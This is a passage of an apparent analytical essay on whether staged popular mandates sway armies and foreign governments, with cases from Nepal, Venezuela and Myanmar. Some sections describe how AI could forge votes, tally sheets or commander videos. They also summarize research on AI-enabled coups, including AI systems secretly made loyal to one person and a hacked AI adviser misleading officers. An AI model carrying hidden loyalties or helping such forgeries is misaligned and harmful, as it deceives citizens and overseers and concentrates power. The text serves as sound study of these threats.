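The early violence may also have given the police a stake in Lukashenko's survival. In the earlier example, an officer ordered to fire on a crowd would obey only if he thought the government had at least a 62 percent chance of surviving. Suppose he has already tortured prisoners, so a new government would punish him even if he now refused. If he refuses and the government falls, he loses 40 instead of gaining 5, so he will obey if he thinks the government has at least a 33 percent chance. A ruler who expects mass protests therefore has a reason to involve his police in crimes early, and his opponents have a reason to offer amnesties.

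More convincing forgeries would not have changed much for Lukashenko. AI could have helped him publish a more plausible figure, such as 57 percent, but the polling-station records would still have contradicted it. When he held a rally in Minsk a week after the vote, reporters found that many attendees had come by bus from other towns. An AI-generated crowd would have been larger, but it would not have changed the pay, fear or Russian support that kept his police loyal. Venezuela's army likewise stood by Nicolás Maduro in 2024 after the opposition published its own copies of the tally sheets.

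### 7,713 votes in Nepal

Nepal's army accepted a leader with a much weaker electoral claim than Lukashenko's. In early September 2025 the government of K. P. Sharma Oli blocked most major social media platforms, which brought young people already angry about corruption into the streets. At least 19 protesters died on 8 September, most of them when police opened fire. The next day crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and the homes of leading politicians, and Oli resigned. The army helped ministers escape by helicopter but did not fight to keep the government in office. That night it took charge of security.

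General Ashok Raj Sigdel, the army chief, then needed someone to negotiate with, but the protesters had no recognized leader. Many of them gathered on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, in a server with more than 100,000 members. After long discussions, they held a poll on who should lead an interim government. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice with a reputation for fighting corruption, won 3,833 of the 7,713 votes. Her votes amounted to about one for every 8,000 people in Nepal.

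Anyone with a Discord account could vote, including foreigners and people with several accounts. Karki's legal claim was weak too, since the constitution provides for a prime minister who comes from parliament. The army still accepted her after talks with representatives of the protesters, and the president swore her in on 12 September, with an election set for 5 March 2026.

The poll was useful to Sigdel because it gave a leaderless movement a single candidate and large numbers of protesters had watched it happen, but he could not have taken 3,833 votes as proof of what the country wanted. Other evidence supported choosing Karki. Kathmandu's popular mayor, Balendra Shah, backed her publicly, and the army could see whether the crowds that had just brought down a government came back once her name was known.

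The credibility of the vote does not explain why the security forces in these three countries behaved differently. Soldiers accepted the least verifiable vote, Nepal's, while the doubtful landslides in Gabon and Belarus had opposite outcomes. In Gabon, a commander whose troops guarded the president stood to gain power himself. In Belarus, the police had good reason to fear a change of government and thought they could prevent one. The Nepali army faced a crowd that had already won, and could end the crisis without shooting anyone or giving up its own position. Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, and Nepal's generals never had to decide whether to remove a sitting leader, because Oli had already left.

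### What a forger could have changed

Nepal is the only one of the three cases in which forged votes might have changed the outcome. Another candidate would have needed at most 3,834 false votes to pass Karki, and AI could run that many accounts and have them argue convincingly in the discussion before the vote. Those votes could have decided which of the candidates the protesters would have tolerated became prime minister, but they could not have installed one of Oli's ministers. The protesters would have noticed at once, and the army would have gained nothing by appointing him.

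In that case the real crowd would have supplied the force, and the forgery would have determined who benefited. This may be the best opportunity for a faction with little support of its own. It could wait until other people had brought a government down, then claim to be their choice while nobody had the time or means to check. Egypt's generals did something similar in 2013 when they interpreted what the crowds wanted, though they commanded an army and didn't need a poll.

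A forger could also imitate soldiers rather than voters. Officers care most about what other officers will do, and in the earlier game with ten commanders, obedience collapsed once four of them openly refused. Four convincing videos of commanders changing sides might have the same effect for an hour or two, if the other commanders saw the videos and could not reach the men shown. Plotters have long bluffed about who supports them, and AI would let them fake the faces and voices of those supposed supporters.

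The best-known attempt to deceive an army in this way failed. In March 2022 hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which a fake Volodymyr Zelensky told his troops to lay down their arms. The video was crude, the government had warned people to expect one, and the real Zelensky replied within hours. No unit is known to have surrendered. Forgeries are much better now, but Ukraine's soldiers also had other reasons to keep fighting, since they faced a foreign invader and trusted their chain of command.

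An army that a dictator has deliberately divided would be easier to fool. Its officers expect betrayal, and calling another unit to ask whether it has mutinied could look like plotting. The ruler could give commanders a secure line and code words for confirming orders, but they could also use that line to organize a coup.

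## Would foreign governments treat a staged mandate as binding?

Foreign governments can give a faction loans, weapons, invitations to summits and access to its country's money abroad. Most deal with whoever controls the state, so a mandate seldom decides who gets this support. In Venezuela, the opposition had unusually good proof that it had won the 2024 presidential election. The United States accepted that proof but later recognized someone other than the opposition's candidate.

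### Control or consent

Recognizing a government means accepting that a particular group speaks for its country, and so can sign treaties and use the state's bank accounts. The usual test is effective control, which means that the group actually commands the country's territory and state apparatus, whether or not it has a right to rule.

Lawyers often illustrate this test with Costa Rica, where the minister of war, Federico Tinoco, seized power in January 1917. He won an election unopposed and governed until 1919. Britain never recognized him, but after he fell it argued that he had been the government, because it wanted his successors to honor his dealings with British companies. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated the dispute in 1923 and agreed that Tinoco had been the government, because he had actually ruled the country for two years. Taft gave little weight to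 other countries' refusal to recognize Tinoco, because they had objected to how he took power without denying that he held it. He rejected the companies' claims on other grounds.

This test spares governments from judging one another's elections. Mexico announced in 1930 that it would stop issuing statements of recognition, which it considered insulting, and Britain stopped formally recognizing governments in 1980. Venezuela took the opposite view under Rómulo Betancourt, who became its elected president in 1959 and refused relations with governments that had come to power by force.

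In *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* (1992), the international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that the law was moving toward Betancourt's position. He expected a government's standing to depend increasingly on whether its people had consented to it, judged by international standards. Human rights treaties already provided for genuine elections, international observers had begun to check them, and governments across the Americas had condemned the 1991 coup against Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. In 1994 the UN Security Council authorized the use of force to restore Aristide.

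Ivory Coast offers perhaps the strongest support for Franck. In 2010 its electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner of the presidential election. The constitutional council then canceled enough votes to give victory to the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo. The UN mission, which was responsible for certifying the result, backed Ouattara. Most governments followed, and the regional central bank cut off Gbagbo's access to the state's accounts. Foreign recognition of Ouattara weakened Gbagbo, but Ouattara still needed an army to remove him. Troops loyal to Ouattara captured Gbagbo in April 2011, after French and UN helicopters had attacked his heavy weapons.

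Recognition can matter a great deal even when it doesn't put anyone in office. In 2019 over 50 countries recognized Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's elected legislature, as caretaker president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Guaidó never controlled the army or the ministries. But in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to follow their government's recognition of him, which kept Maduro from using nearly $2 billion in Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England.

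### Maduro's 51.2 percent

Venezuela's government kept the opposition's strongest candidate out of the 2024 election. According to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), María Corina Machado won the opposition primary with 93 percent of the vote, but officials had imposed a 15-year ban on her holding office. Her first substitute couldn't register, supposedly because of computer problems. The opposition finally ran Edmundo González, a retired ambassador.

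Hours after the polls closed on 28 July, the electoral council announced that Maduro had won with 51.2 percent to González's 44.2 percent. It blamed the delay on a cyberattack.

The council gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. These are the whole numbers closest to 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 percent of the total. With about 10 million votes, one candidate's total would land that close to a round tenth of a percent about once in 10,000 elections, and two candidates' totals would both do so about once in 100 million. Someone apparently calculated the votes from the percentages. An official given only rounded percentages could have done this innocently, but the council never published the polling-station results that would have shown whether the percentages were real.

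The opposition did publish results by polling station, using copies of the tally sheets that its witnesses had kept from most stations. These showed González winning by about two to one. On 22 August the Supreme Court ruled that Maduro had won and that the opposition's sheets were "faked", but the government never released the originals. The EUAA reports that by the time of the ruling, protests had led to 24 deaths and more than 2,000 detentions.

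The army stayed with Maduro. A year after the vote, Juan Cruz wrote in *Experts React* (Winkler, Cruz and colleagues) that there had been no serious signs of military dissent in years. Machado had appealed directly to soldiers during the campaign, with more success than earlier opposition leaders. But the army's factions still thought they were better off under Maduro than under anyone else, including one of their own.

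Foreign governments divided largely according to their existing relations with Maduro. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba congratulated him. The United States declared on 1 August that González had won. Argentina and Peru also sided with González, and the European Parliament recognized him in September.

The responses of Brazil and Colombia are more informative, because their left-wing presidents had been on good terms with Maduro and would probably have preferred to accept his victory. They asked him to publish the official tally sheets, and when he didn't, they declined to endorse the result. In October 2024 Brazil also blocked Venezuela from joining the BRICS group of emerging economies, which Maduro badly wanted. The opposition's evidence led both countries to withhold their approval, but they maintained diplomatic relations and sent their ambassadors to his inauguration in January 2025.

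### Washington chooses a successor

The State Department was still calling González Venezuela's "rightful president" in January 2025. By that summer Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats not to comment on the legitimacy of foreign elections, as Winkler and colleagues note.

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. González had by far the best claim to replace him, but President Donald Trump backed Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's appointed vice president. Trump said Machado was "a very nice woman" who lacked support and respect inside the country. This is implausible as a claim about voters, who had chosen González, her stand-in, by two to one, but it makes more sense as a claim about the officers and officials who would have had to obey her.

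Rodríguez didn't need a staged mandate, because a court ruling provided a legal title with less effort than an election would have. *Trump chose not to restore democracy in Venezuela* (Garcia Cano, 2026) explains that the constitution requires an election within 30 days if a president becomes permanently unavailable. The Supreme Court, staffed by Maduro's loyalists, declared his absence "temporary". That allowed the vice president to take over for 90 days, which the legislature could extend to six months.

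Foreign acceptance followed within months. The United States restored diplomatic relations on 5 March 2026, and Trump recognized Rodríguez as president three days later, according to the EUAA's *Aftermath of US intervention*. In April he lifted the American sanctions on her. The International Monetary Fund resumed dealings with Venezuela that month, after a majority of the Fund's voting members had recognized her government. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) reports that this later gave Venezuela access to about $346 million for rebuilding after two earthquakes in June. The European Union and Canada kept their sanctions on her.

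Rodríguez could offer the United States concessions that González could not, because they required control of the ministries, the state oil company and the security forces. González had won more votes, but no ministry would have carried out his orders. Rodríguez loosened ties with Cuba and Iran and let the United States control Venezuela's oil sales. Trump said in July that the United States had collected more than $13 billion from those sales.

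Effective control alone doesn't explain Washington's conduct. Maduro was in control until American forces removed him on 3 January, and Trump warned Rodríguez that she would suffer a worse fate than Maduro if she didn't cooperate. The United States could have made the same threats on behalf of González, but it would then have had to rely on officers who had spent 17 months enforcing the fraud against him and had reason to fear prosecution, or replace them with American troops. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service think the administration preferred stability to a potentially chaotic transition.

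### The assembly of 2015

When Washington did want a democratic mandate in Venezuela, it chose the 2015 legislative election over the more recent presidential election that it had said González won. In June 2026 it sent Dinorah Figuera, who heads what remains of the National Assembly elected in 2015, to Caracas to open talks with Rodríguez's brother Jorge, who leads the current legislature. The term of Figuera's assembly should have ended in January 2021, but the State Department called it the "last internationally recognized democratically elected entity in Venezuela".

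Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* gives a likely explanation. The old assembly still had recognized legal standing over foreign assets such as the Bank of England gold and the US refiner Citgo. Foreign investors also worried that courts might one day void laws passed by the current legislature, which was chosen in a disputed election. An agreement between the two bodies could address both problems, so the old assembly's signature is useful to people with money at stake, even though it has no soldiers and probably few active supporters.

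González's mandate still has some effect, even though Rodríguez passed the six-month limit on her interim rule in July 2026 without calling an election and Trump said in September that it was too soon to consider one. Machado returned on 25 October after about ten months abroad, and tens of thousands of people greeted her, according to i24NEWS's *Machado returns to Venezuela after 10 months abroad* (2026). Rubio said that Rodríguez's government had agreed not to interfere with her return, according to CBS News' *Venezuelan officials allowed opposition leader Maria Corina Machado to return, Rubio says*.

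A few days later, Estrategia & Negocios' *Delcy promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero evita fijar una fecha* (2026) reported that Rodríguez had promised an election with international observers but set no date. RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) describes an American road map under which she would declare the presidency vacant in 2027. Silva's *Venezuela Talks Weigh Five Election Reforms* (2026) reports that in November the negotiators were discussing reforms that included a new electoral council and changes to the laws that disqualify candidates. In early December Rodríguez and Machado were in effect campaigning for an election that still had no date, and El Día's *Delcy Rodríguez y María Corina Machado, en campaña electoral adelantada* (2026) observes that only Rodríguez had the power to carry out her program.

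Washington may eventually need Rodríguez to hold an election. In July the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that would stop the State Department from using its money to lift sanctions on Venezuela unless the secretary of state certified that free and fair elections had taken place. If the bill becomes law, an administration that wants to lift the sanctions will have a strong reason to accept whatever election Rodríguez holds as free and fair.

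### Myanmar's generals hold a vote

Myanmar's army has already tried to use an election to gain foreign acceptance. General Min Aung Hlaing, who led the 2021 coup, held a general election in three rounds between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. The authorities had dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party and kept her in prison, and criticizing the election was punishable by prison.

The civil war prevented voting in constituencies across 102 townships in Myanmar, according to The Pioneer's *Myanmar’s president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026). The country has 330 townships, so this affected nearly a third of them. The army's party won 232 of the 263 lower-house seats that the election filled, and the army appoints another quarter of parliament. Parliament chose Min Aung Hlaing as president, and he took office in April.

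The new president failed both tests for recognition, because he had no credible mandate and didn't control much of the country. But he held the capital, the central bank and most of the border crossings that mattered to his neighbors' trade, or at least had a better chance than anyone else of recovering them.

Neighboring governments have mostly dealt with Myanmar's president individually while shutting him out as a group. In July he made a state visit to Laos, his first as president to another member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) (The Straits Times, *Myanmar ex-junta chief makes first ASEAN outing as civilian leader*, 2026). The Thai prime minister urged ASEAN in August to reconsider its policy of isolating Myanmar's leaders, but activists and analysts quoted in one article doubted that ASEAN would formally accept him (Burma News International, *Despite Thai Push,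 Myanmar Junta Unlikely to Gain Full ASEAN Acceptance*). Malaysia attached a disclaimer when it invited him in September (Dominican Republic Post, *Myanmar’s coup leader-turned-president wins back neighbours despite war*, 2026).

By November Min Aung Hlaing had visited five ASEAN members, including Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam. ASEAN still didn't invite him to its summit that month, which Myanmar Now's *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026) calls a blow to his efforts to win acceptance. ASEAN's leaders said Myanmar had made too little progress on the peace plan they adopted in 2021. He told parliament that their statement was unreasonable and that he would review Myanmar's relations with the bloc, according to The New Indian Express' *Myanmar's leader accuses Southeast Asian bloc of unfair treatment* (2026).

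The election probably did not cause even the individual visits. Min Aung Hlaing had attended a regional summit in Bangkok in April 2025, and Russia and China had both received him that year, months before the vote. These governments wanted trade, border security or arms sales from whoever held the capital. The election probably made visits easier to defend for governments like Malaysia's, which had criticized the coup, because they could now say they were receiving a president.

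In November 2025, before Myanmar's election had taken place, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it would end temporary protection from deportation for people from Myanmar. Among the improvements it cited were the army's plans for free and fair elections. American officials wanted to reduce such protections for many nationalities, so the army's promise is unlikely to have persuaded them.

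### Elections after coups

Goemans and Marinov's *Electoral Reversals* (2011) collected data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Before 1990, the great majority of successful coups installed a leader who kept power. After 1990, 74 percent led to competitive elections within five years.

They explain the change with a model of a plotter who makes two decisions. He first decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability α. If it succeeds, he can try to keep power without an election, which works with probability β and is worth 1 to him. Or he can hold a free election, after which he gets the policies that the typical voter wants, worth t_m to him. If he never attempts the coup, he gets t_sq, the value of leaving things as they are. Failure at either stage is worth nothing. He therefore holds an election when

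t_m > β

and attempts the coup in the first place when

α × (the larger of β and t_m) > t_sq

Foreign governments are usually too slow to stop a coup, but they have months afterward to withhold aid, which lowers β. In poor countries that depend on aid, the threat of losing it can be enough to make an election the better choice. That threat also makes coups less attractive in the first place, which may help explain why there were fewer of them after 1990.

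Goemans and Marinov found that after the Cold War, countries more dependent on Western aid were more likely to hold competitive elections following a coup. They found no such link for the years 1960 to 1990. The change supports their argument that foreign pressure mattered, because coup plotters in poor countries didn't cause the Soviet collapse that freed Western donors to insist on elections. But other things also changed around 1990, including the example set by dozens of newly democratic countries.

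The model doesn't include staged elections, but they are easy to add. Suppose a coup has a 50 percent chance of success, leaving things alone is worth 0.26, and a free election is worth 0.5. Without foreign pressure, a coup leader has a 60 percent chance of keeping power. If donors cut off aid, that chance falls to 40 percent, but if they accept a staged election, it recovers to 55 percent.

| Foreign donors | Best choice after a coup | Value of that choice | Value of attempting a coup |
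|---|---|---|---|
| Apply no pressure | Hold no election | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Insist on a free election | Hold a free election | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Accept a staged election | Hold a staged election | 0.55 | 0.275 |

Donors deter a coup plotter only if they insist on a free election afterward. If they will accept a staged one, they get an election but restore his incentive to attempt a coup.

Some foreign rules give coup leaders a reason to stage an election. American law cuts off most aid to a government after a military coup, but lets aid resume once a democratically elected government has taken office. The African Union suspends members after coups, and its charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow. Yet the Union readmitted Gabon within weeks of the April 2025 election, which the coup leader, General Oligui, officially won by a landslide.

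Goemans and Marinov's data end in 2001, when Western donors had few competitors. Since then, China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies have given coup leaders alternatives. Burkina Faso's officers, for example, turned to Russia for support and have held no election. If such alternatives spread, coup leaders may have less reason to hold even a staged election for foreign approval.

### Friendly observers

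A regime that wants its election accepted abroad usually invites observers. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde explains why even governments that cheat do this. Governments that meant to hold honest elections invited foreigners to watch, which showed they had nothing to hide. Once enough of them did so, a government that refused looked guilty. By 2006, foreigners were observing about four-fifths of national elections, up from almost none in the early 1960s.

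A cheat can escape this dilemma by choosing observers who won't criticize him. In *Zombies Ahead*, Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather call them low-quality monitors, meaning groups that tend to approve even badly flawed elections. Many belong to regional organizations dominated by authoritarian governments. After Ukraine's rigged presidential runoff in November 2004, for example, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics led by Russia, called the vote legitimate. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had found that it fell well short of international standards.

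A government can easily get foreign visitors to endorse its election. It pays for their flights and hotels, takes them to orderly polling stations in the capital and has them speak to state television that evening. They may honestly report that they saw nothing wrong, because they didn't see the courts disqualify candidates or officials add up the results. A serious observer mission sends people months before the vote to follow the campaign and spreads its observers around the country.

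Even respectable institutions sometimes give a regime the endorsement it wants. After Azerbaijan's presidential election in October 2013, visiting members of the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's assembly praised the process as "free, fair and transparent". The OSCE's election experts, who had been in the country for weeks, rated the count bad or very bad in 58 percent of the polling stations where they watched it. Investigators appointed by the Council of Europe's assembly later found strong suspicions that Azerbaijan had corrupted some of the assembly's members.

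Conflicting verdicts from election observers help a regime because its partners can quote whichever one suits them. Maduro withdrew his invitation to EU observers two months before Venezuela's 2024 election but welcomed hundreds of sympathetic visitors. He also let in a small mission from the Carter Center, an American organization, which concluded that the election could not be considered democratic. Myanmar's army hosted observers from Russia, China and Belarus, among others, while ASEAN sent none.

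AI could write a friendly observer mission's report and fill it with plausible interviews and statistics, but this would save the regime very little because hardly anyone reads these reports. The regime mainly needs recognizable people from recognizable institutions to appear on camera, and it can already get them by paying for their trip.

### Pretext or constraint

A staged mandate might matter abroad in two ways. It could give foreign governments a pretext for doing what they already wanted to do, or it could push them into accepting a ruler they would rather have refused. Only in the second case would they be treating the mandate as binding, because they would be acting against their own preference.

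Most of the evidence suggests that foreign governments use a staged mandate as a pretext for what they already wanted to do. China, Russia and Thailand were dealing with Min Aung Hlaing before he held an election, and the American officials who cited his plans for one were looking for reasons to end deportation protections. Governments that wanted to keep him out of ASEAN's summits did so despite his election. In Venezuela, Maduro's official victory won over few governments that weren't already friendly to him, and Rodríguez got American recognition without winning any election.

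Foreign governments that press for elections can still find it hard to reject a staged one. If they have told a coup leader for years that he must hold a vote, he can hold a bad one and accuse them of changing the terms if they reject it. Their own rules may also make an election the condition for restoring aid or membership. Each partner that accepts him then gives the others less reason to hold out, because their companies lose contracts while his isolation achieves less. Something like this may be happening in ASEAN, whose leaders talked in November of "calibrated engagement" with Myanmar. But it is hard to tell whether a government that changes its position was worn down or had been waiting for an excuse.

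The clearest case of a mandate constraining a foreign government involves a genuine one. Brazil's president would have found it easier to congratulate Maduro, but didn't because of the tally sheets. Good evidence of what voters wanted can keep friendly governments from endorsing a ruler's fraud, even if it can't make anyone act on behalf of the winner.

AI might help a faction most when a friendly government asks for evidence, as Brazil did in 2024. Maduro couldn't meet Brazil's request for the official tally sheets, probably because honest ones would have shown that he lost. Today software could produce some 30,000 consistent sheets, one for each voting machine, that gave him 51.2 percent of the vote. His electoral council controlled the machines, so it might even have been able to give the forgeries valid security codes. They would not have fooled the Brazilian intelligence service for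 long, since the opposition held copies that its own witnesses had collected on election night. But even without believing the forgeries, a friendly government could have said that there were two sets of documents, that it had no way to choose between them, and that the matter belonged to Venezuela's courts.

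## What can real supporters do that simulated ones cannot?

A friendly government might cite forged tally sheets, but the invented voters on them can't do anything for the ruler. Real supporters can keep a country running, or stop it by going on strike. They can fill a street so that troops have to push through them. They pay taxes, mostly without being forced to, and they staff the offices that make the payments and arrests a ruler orders. Many have relatives in the army, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include them. Of the four uses of a mandate, this capacity to act is the only one that faked images and counts can't supply.

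If rivals have respected mandates mainly because of this capacity, mandates could lose their force once machines can do the same work.

### Did capacity make mandates binding?

A state physically depends on its population's cooperation and can break down if enough people refuse orders, as *Automation and political power* argues. A ruler who dislikes a mandate can therefore compare the cost of yielding to it with the cost of losing that cooperation. Let h be the share of his revenue that depends on people's work, q the share of that work his opponents would withhold, and g the share of revenue he would give up by yielding. He does better to yield when

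h × q > g

Suppose his opponents would withhold 30 percent of the work, and yielding would cost him 15 percent of his revenue:

| Revenue that depends on people's work | Revenue lost in a strike | Better choice for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | Yield |
| 50% | 15% | Either |
| 20% | 6% | Refuse |

Simulated supporters do no work, so q is zero for them in every row. They can help a faction only while the ruler thinks they are real, and a failed call for a general strike would expose them within a day.

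History supports this account only in part. For thousands of years peasants grew nearly all the food and had no vote. Rulers needed peasants as a group but could replace any one of them, and peasants found it hard to act together. Early factory workers were in a similar position, and their protests did not force owners or governments to improve pay and conditions. According to *An overview of arguments for concern about automation*, this changed in the second half of the 19th century, when jobs began to require more skill and workers became harder to replace. Workers won the right to strike and form unions, which arguably helped them push for democratic change. Politicians then had a reason to extend the vote further, to win the new voters' support.

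Oil states suggest that governments listen less to people whose money they don't need. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, gave rough figures in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf monarchies and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because 30 percent isn't enough for a government to do without taxes. There are too few countries here to tell which explanation is right.

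The capacity to strike or protest has often failed to make a mandate binding. Mass strikes did not undo Myanmar's coup, and the crowds in Minsk did not remove Lukashenko. Some mandates have worked without any crowd. The House Democrats who voted with Reagan in 1981 feared losing their seats, and Venezuela's old assembly was useful in 2026 because foreign courts recognized its signature. In both cases a working legal system backed the mandate. Where no such system restrained the people with guns, as in Manila in 1986 or Kathmandu in 2025, it took a crowd to make them give way.

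### Seizing power without supporters

Someone who could do without people's cooperation might not need a mandate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts, with robots to do the physical work, could replace them all.

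The plotters would need to control enough of these systems, and Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to do it. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have them pass that loyalty on to later systems, including ones the army buys. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to hack the army's machines or build their own.

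Coup plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other forces didn't intervene. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10 percent of an automated army could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

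AI would also make it easier to stay in power. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied. He argues that such a government could use sufficiently capable AI to replace the people who would not cooperate. A ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped him take power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario, requiring no robots, in which plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers in an army have come to rely on. They use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support in the military. In the game with ten commanders, this would directly change what each commander expects the others to do. A staged mandate tries to change the same expectations less directly.

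The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when Davidson and colleagues published it in April 2025. It also depends on governments or armies deploying this AI without adequate safeguards, or on a few people getting exclusive use of it. Davidson and colleagues think military competition could lead to hasty deployment. But an army could buy from several suppliers, divide command among many officers and train its machines to refuse illegal orders. Machines that reliably followed the law might resist a coup better than soldiers do, since nobody could frighten or bribe them. Plotters might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them, as Hadshar points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

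### Elections that decide very little

Hadshar also thinks most people could lose their political power without a coup. She doesn't expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. She imagines small groups inside the parties choosing candidates with the help of AI systems that favor the companies running them. In this scenario, nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and the most generous one wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

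Nobody in this future has to fake a popular mandate. The votes are real and the count may be honest, but the winner has little left to decide. If AI also speeds up events enough, many of the important choices will be made between elections.

The earlier calculation suggests why a ruler might keep paying people after he stops obeying them. If AI makes his state ten times richer, a handout that used to cost 15 percent of revenue now costs 1.5 percent, and he would rather pay that than face even the 6 percent loss in the table's last row. But he could still lose nearly everything if he let voters decide who controls the AI.

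Retired and unemployed people can vote although the state doesn't depend on their work, which suggests that political rights rest on something else as well. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, doubted that people would accept losing rights that others had spent decades winning. Hadshar agrees that beliefs about who deserves a say matter, but she isn't confident that they will be enough. Only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and beliefs could change quickly and strangely once AI produces more of what people read. Retired people are also an imperfect test, because they have working children and belong to an electorate that the state still needs.

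She expects the change to be uneven. If AI replaces office workers first, manual workers may have more leverage for a while, and they could use it to strengthen institutions before they lose it.

### A loss of influence that nobody plans

Hadshar's oligarchs are human, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people as a whole could lose control of their societies, even if no human or machine plots to take it. Voting is the most visible way people influence a state. They also influence it because it needs their taxes, their labor and their willingness to enforce its orders.

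AI could weaken each of these even while elections continue. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or protect their freedoms. Automated police don't refuse orders. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need AI just to understand them. Each step may look sensible at the time, because a state that keeps relying on slower and more expensive people risks falling behind its competitors.

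Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and public opinion can either check or reinforce changes in one another. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let it replace more. In their account, even redistribution weakens citizens politically, because those who live on government payments depend on the government instead of the government depending on their taxes.

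Much of this argument assumes that machines will become better than people at almost everything and that competition will defeat attempts to hold them back. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled the effect of automation on work. In their model, if automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. But if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. So people could remain necessary for a long time, but this isn't guaranteed.

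In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) disputes that society would let this happen. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and that they say little about revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, with the European Union's labor protections perhaps softening the shock.

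These objections make a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. In the earlier formula, anger raises q, the share of work that people withhold, while automation lowers h, the share of revenue that depends on their work. Once h is close to zero, even a strike by the whole population would barely reduce the ruler's revenue. Resistance therefore has the best chance while the ruler still needs people's work, and much of what Jedlička describes would happen then.

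### While people are still needed

Nobody has ever seen a state that could do without its people, so claims about how much popular mandates would matter in one rest on reasoning, not evidence. Their importance seems to depend on how far automation has gone and how many factions control the machines.

As long as governments need people to work and to use force, a real mandate is worth roughly what the supporters could do, multiplied by the chance that they would do it. A faction would stage a mandate because bluffing about both is much easier than organizing millions of people. The bluff is most useful in a short contest, when a rival may give way before anyone calls on the supporters to strike, or when a real crowd is looking for a leader and the faction can use fake support to suggest one.

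Partial automation would change whose support matters. Suppose AI has replaced most clerks and accountants but not electricians, truck drivers or infantry. A faction supported by 60 percent of former office workers may then be weaker than one supported by 20 percent of the people who keep the power on. An election counts all of them equally, so even an honest landslide would be weaker evidence of who would win a fight. Rivals would have reason to discount it, and forgers would have reason to imitate a few thousand electrical engineers instead of millions of citizens. That forgery would be easier to detect, because a rival could call the power stations to check.

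### Rival factions with their own machines

Suppose two factions each control an automated army and the factories that supply it. Voters can't fight or strike effectively, so a mandate no longer indicates which faction would win a war. But the factions may still want a way to settle disputes without fighting.

Say the factions are competing over a prize of 100. Under an agreed election, the winner takes 60 and the loser 40. In a war, the victor takes everything, but each side loses 30 from the fighting. If the loser of the election has an even chance of winning a war, it can expect only 20 from fighting, so it accepts the 40. As with Przeworski's coin toss, its acceptance doesn't depend on the voters' strength. The factions obey because they have a convention, and the loser expects to do worse by breaking it than by accepting defeat.

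Rival elites could toss a coin to settle a contest, but an election has some advantages. It is already familiar, it gives the loser another chance later, and neither side fully controls the outcome. Chile's 1988 plebiscite is probably the nearest precedent. The junta's commanders let Pinochet lose under rules they had agreed among themselves, although the voters had no army. The precedent is only partial because those voters could still have held mass protests.

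In this example, the convention breaks down once the loser thinks it has more than a 70 percent chance of winning a war. Armies of people take years to recruit and train, but if one faction's AI could design and build better weapons in months, an election might keep the peace for less than a year.

A faction that secretly forged an election count would win power if its rival never found out, but the rival would have capable AI and a strong reason to check. Once the rival concluded that it could never win an election, it would have less reason to accept the next result. The factions might instead stage an election together, dividing the offices in private and then publishing a result that matched the deal. Everyone with power would know the result was false, but their subordinates would still learn from it whom to obey.

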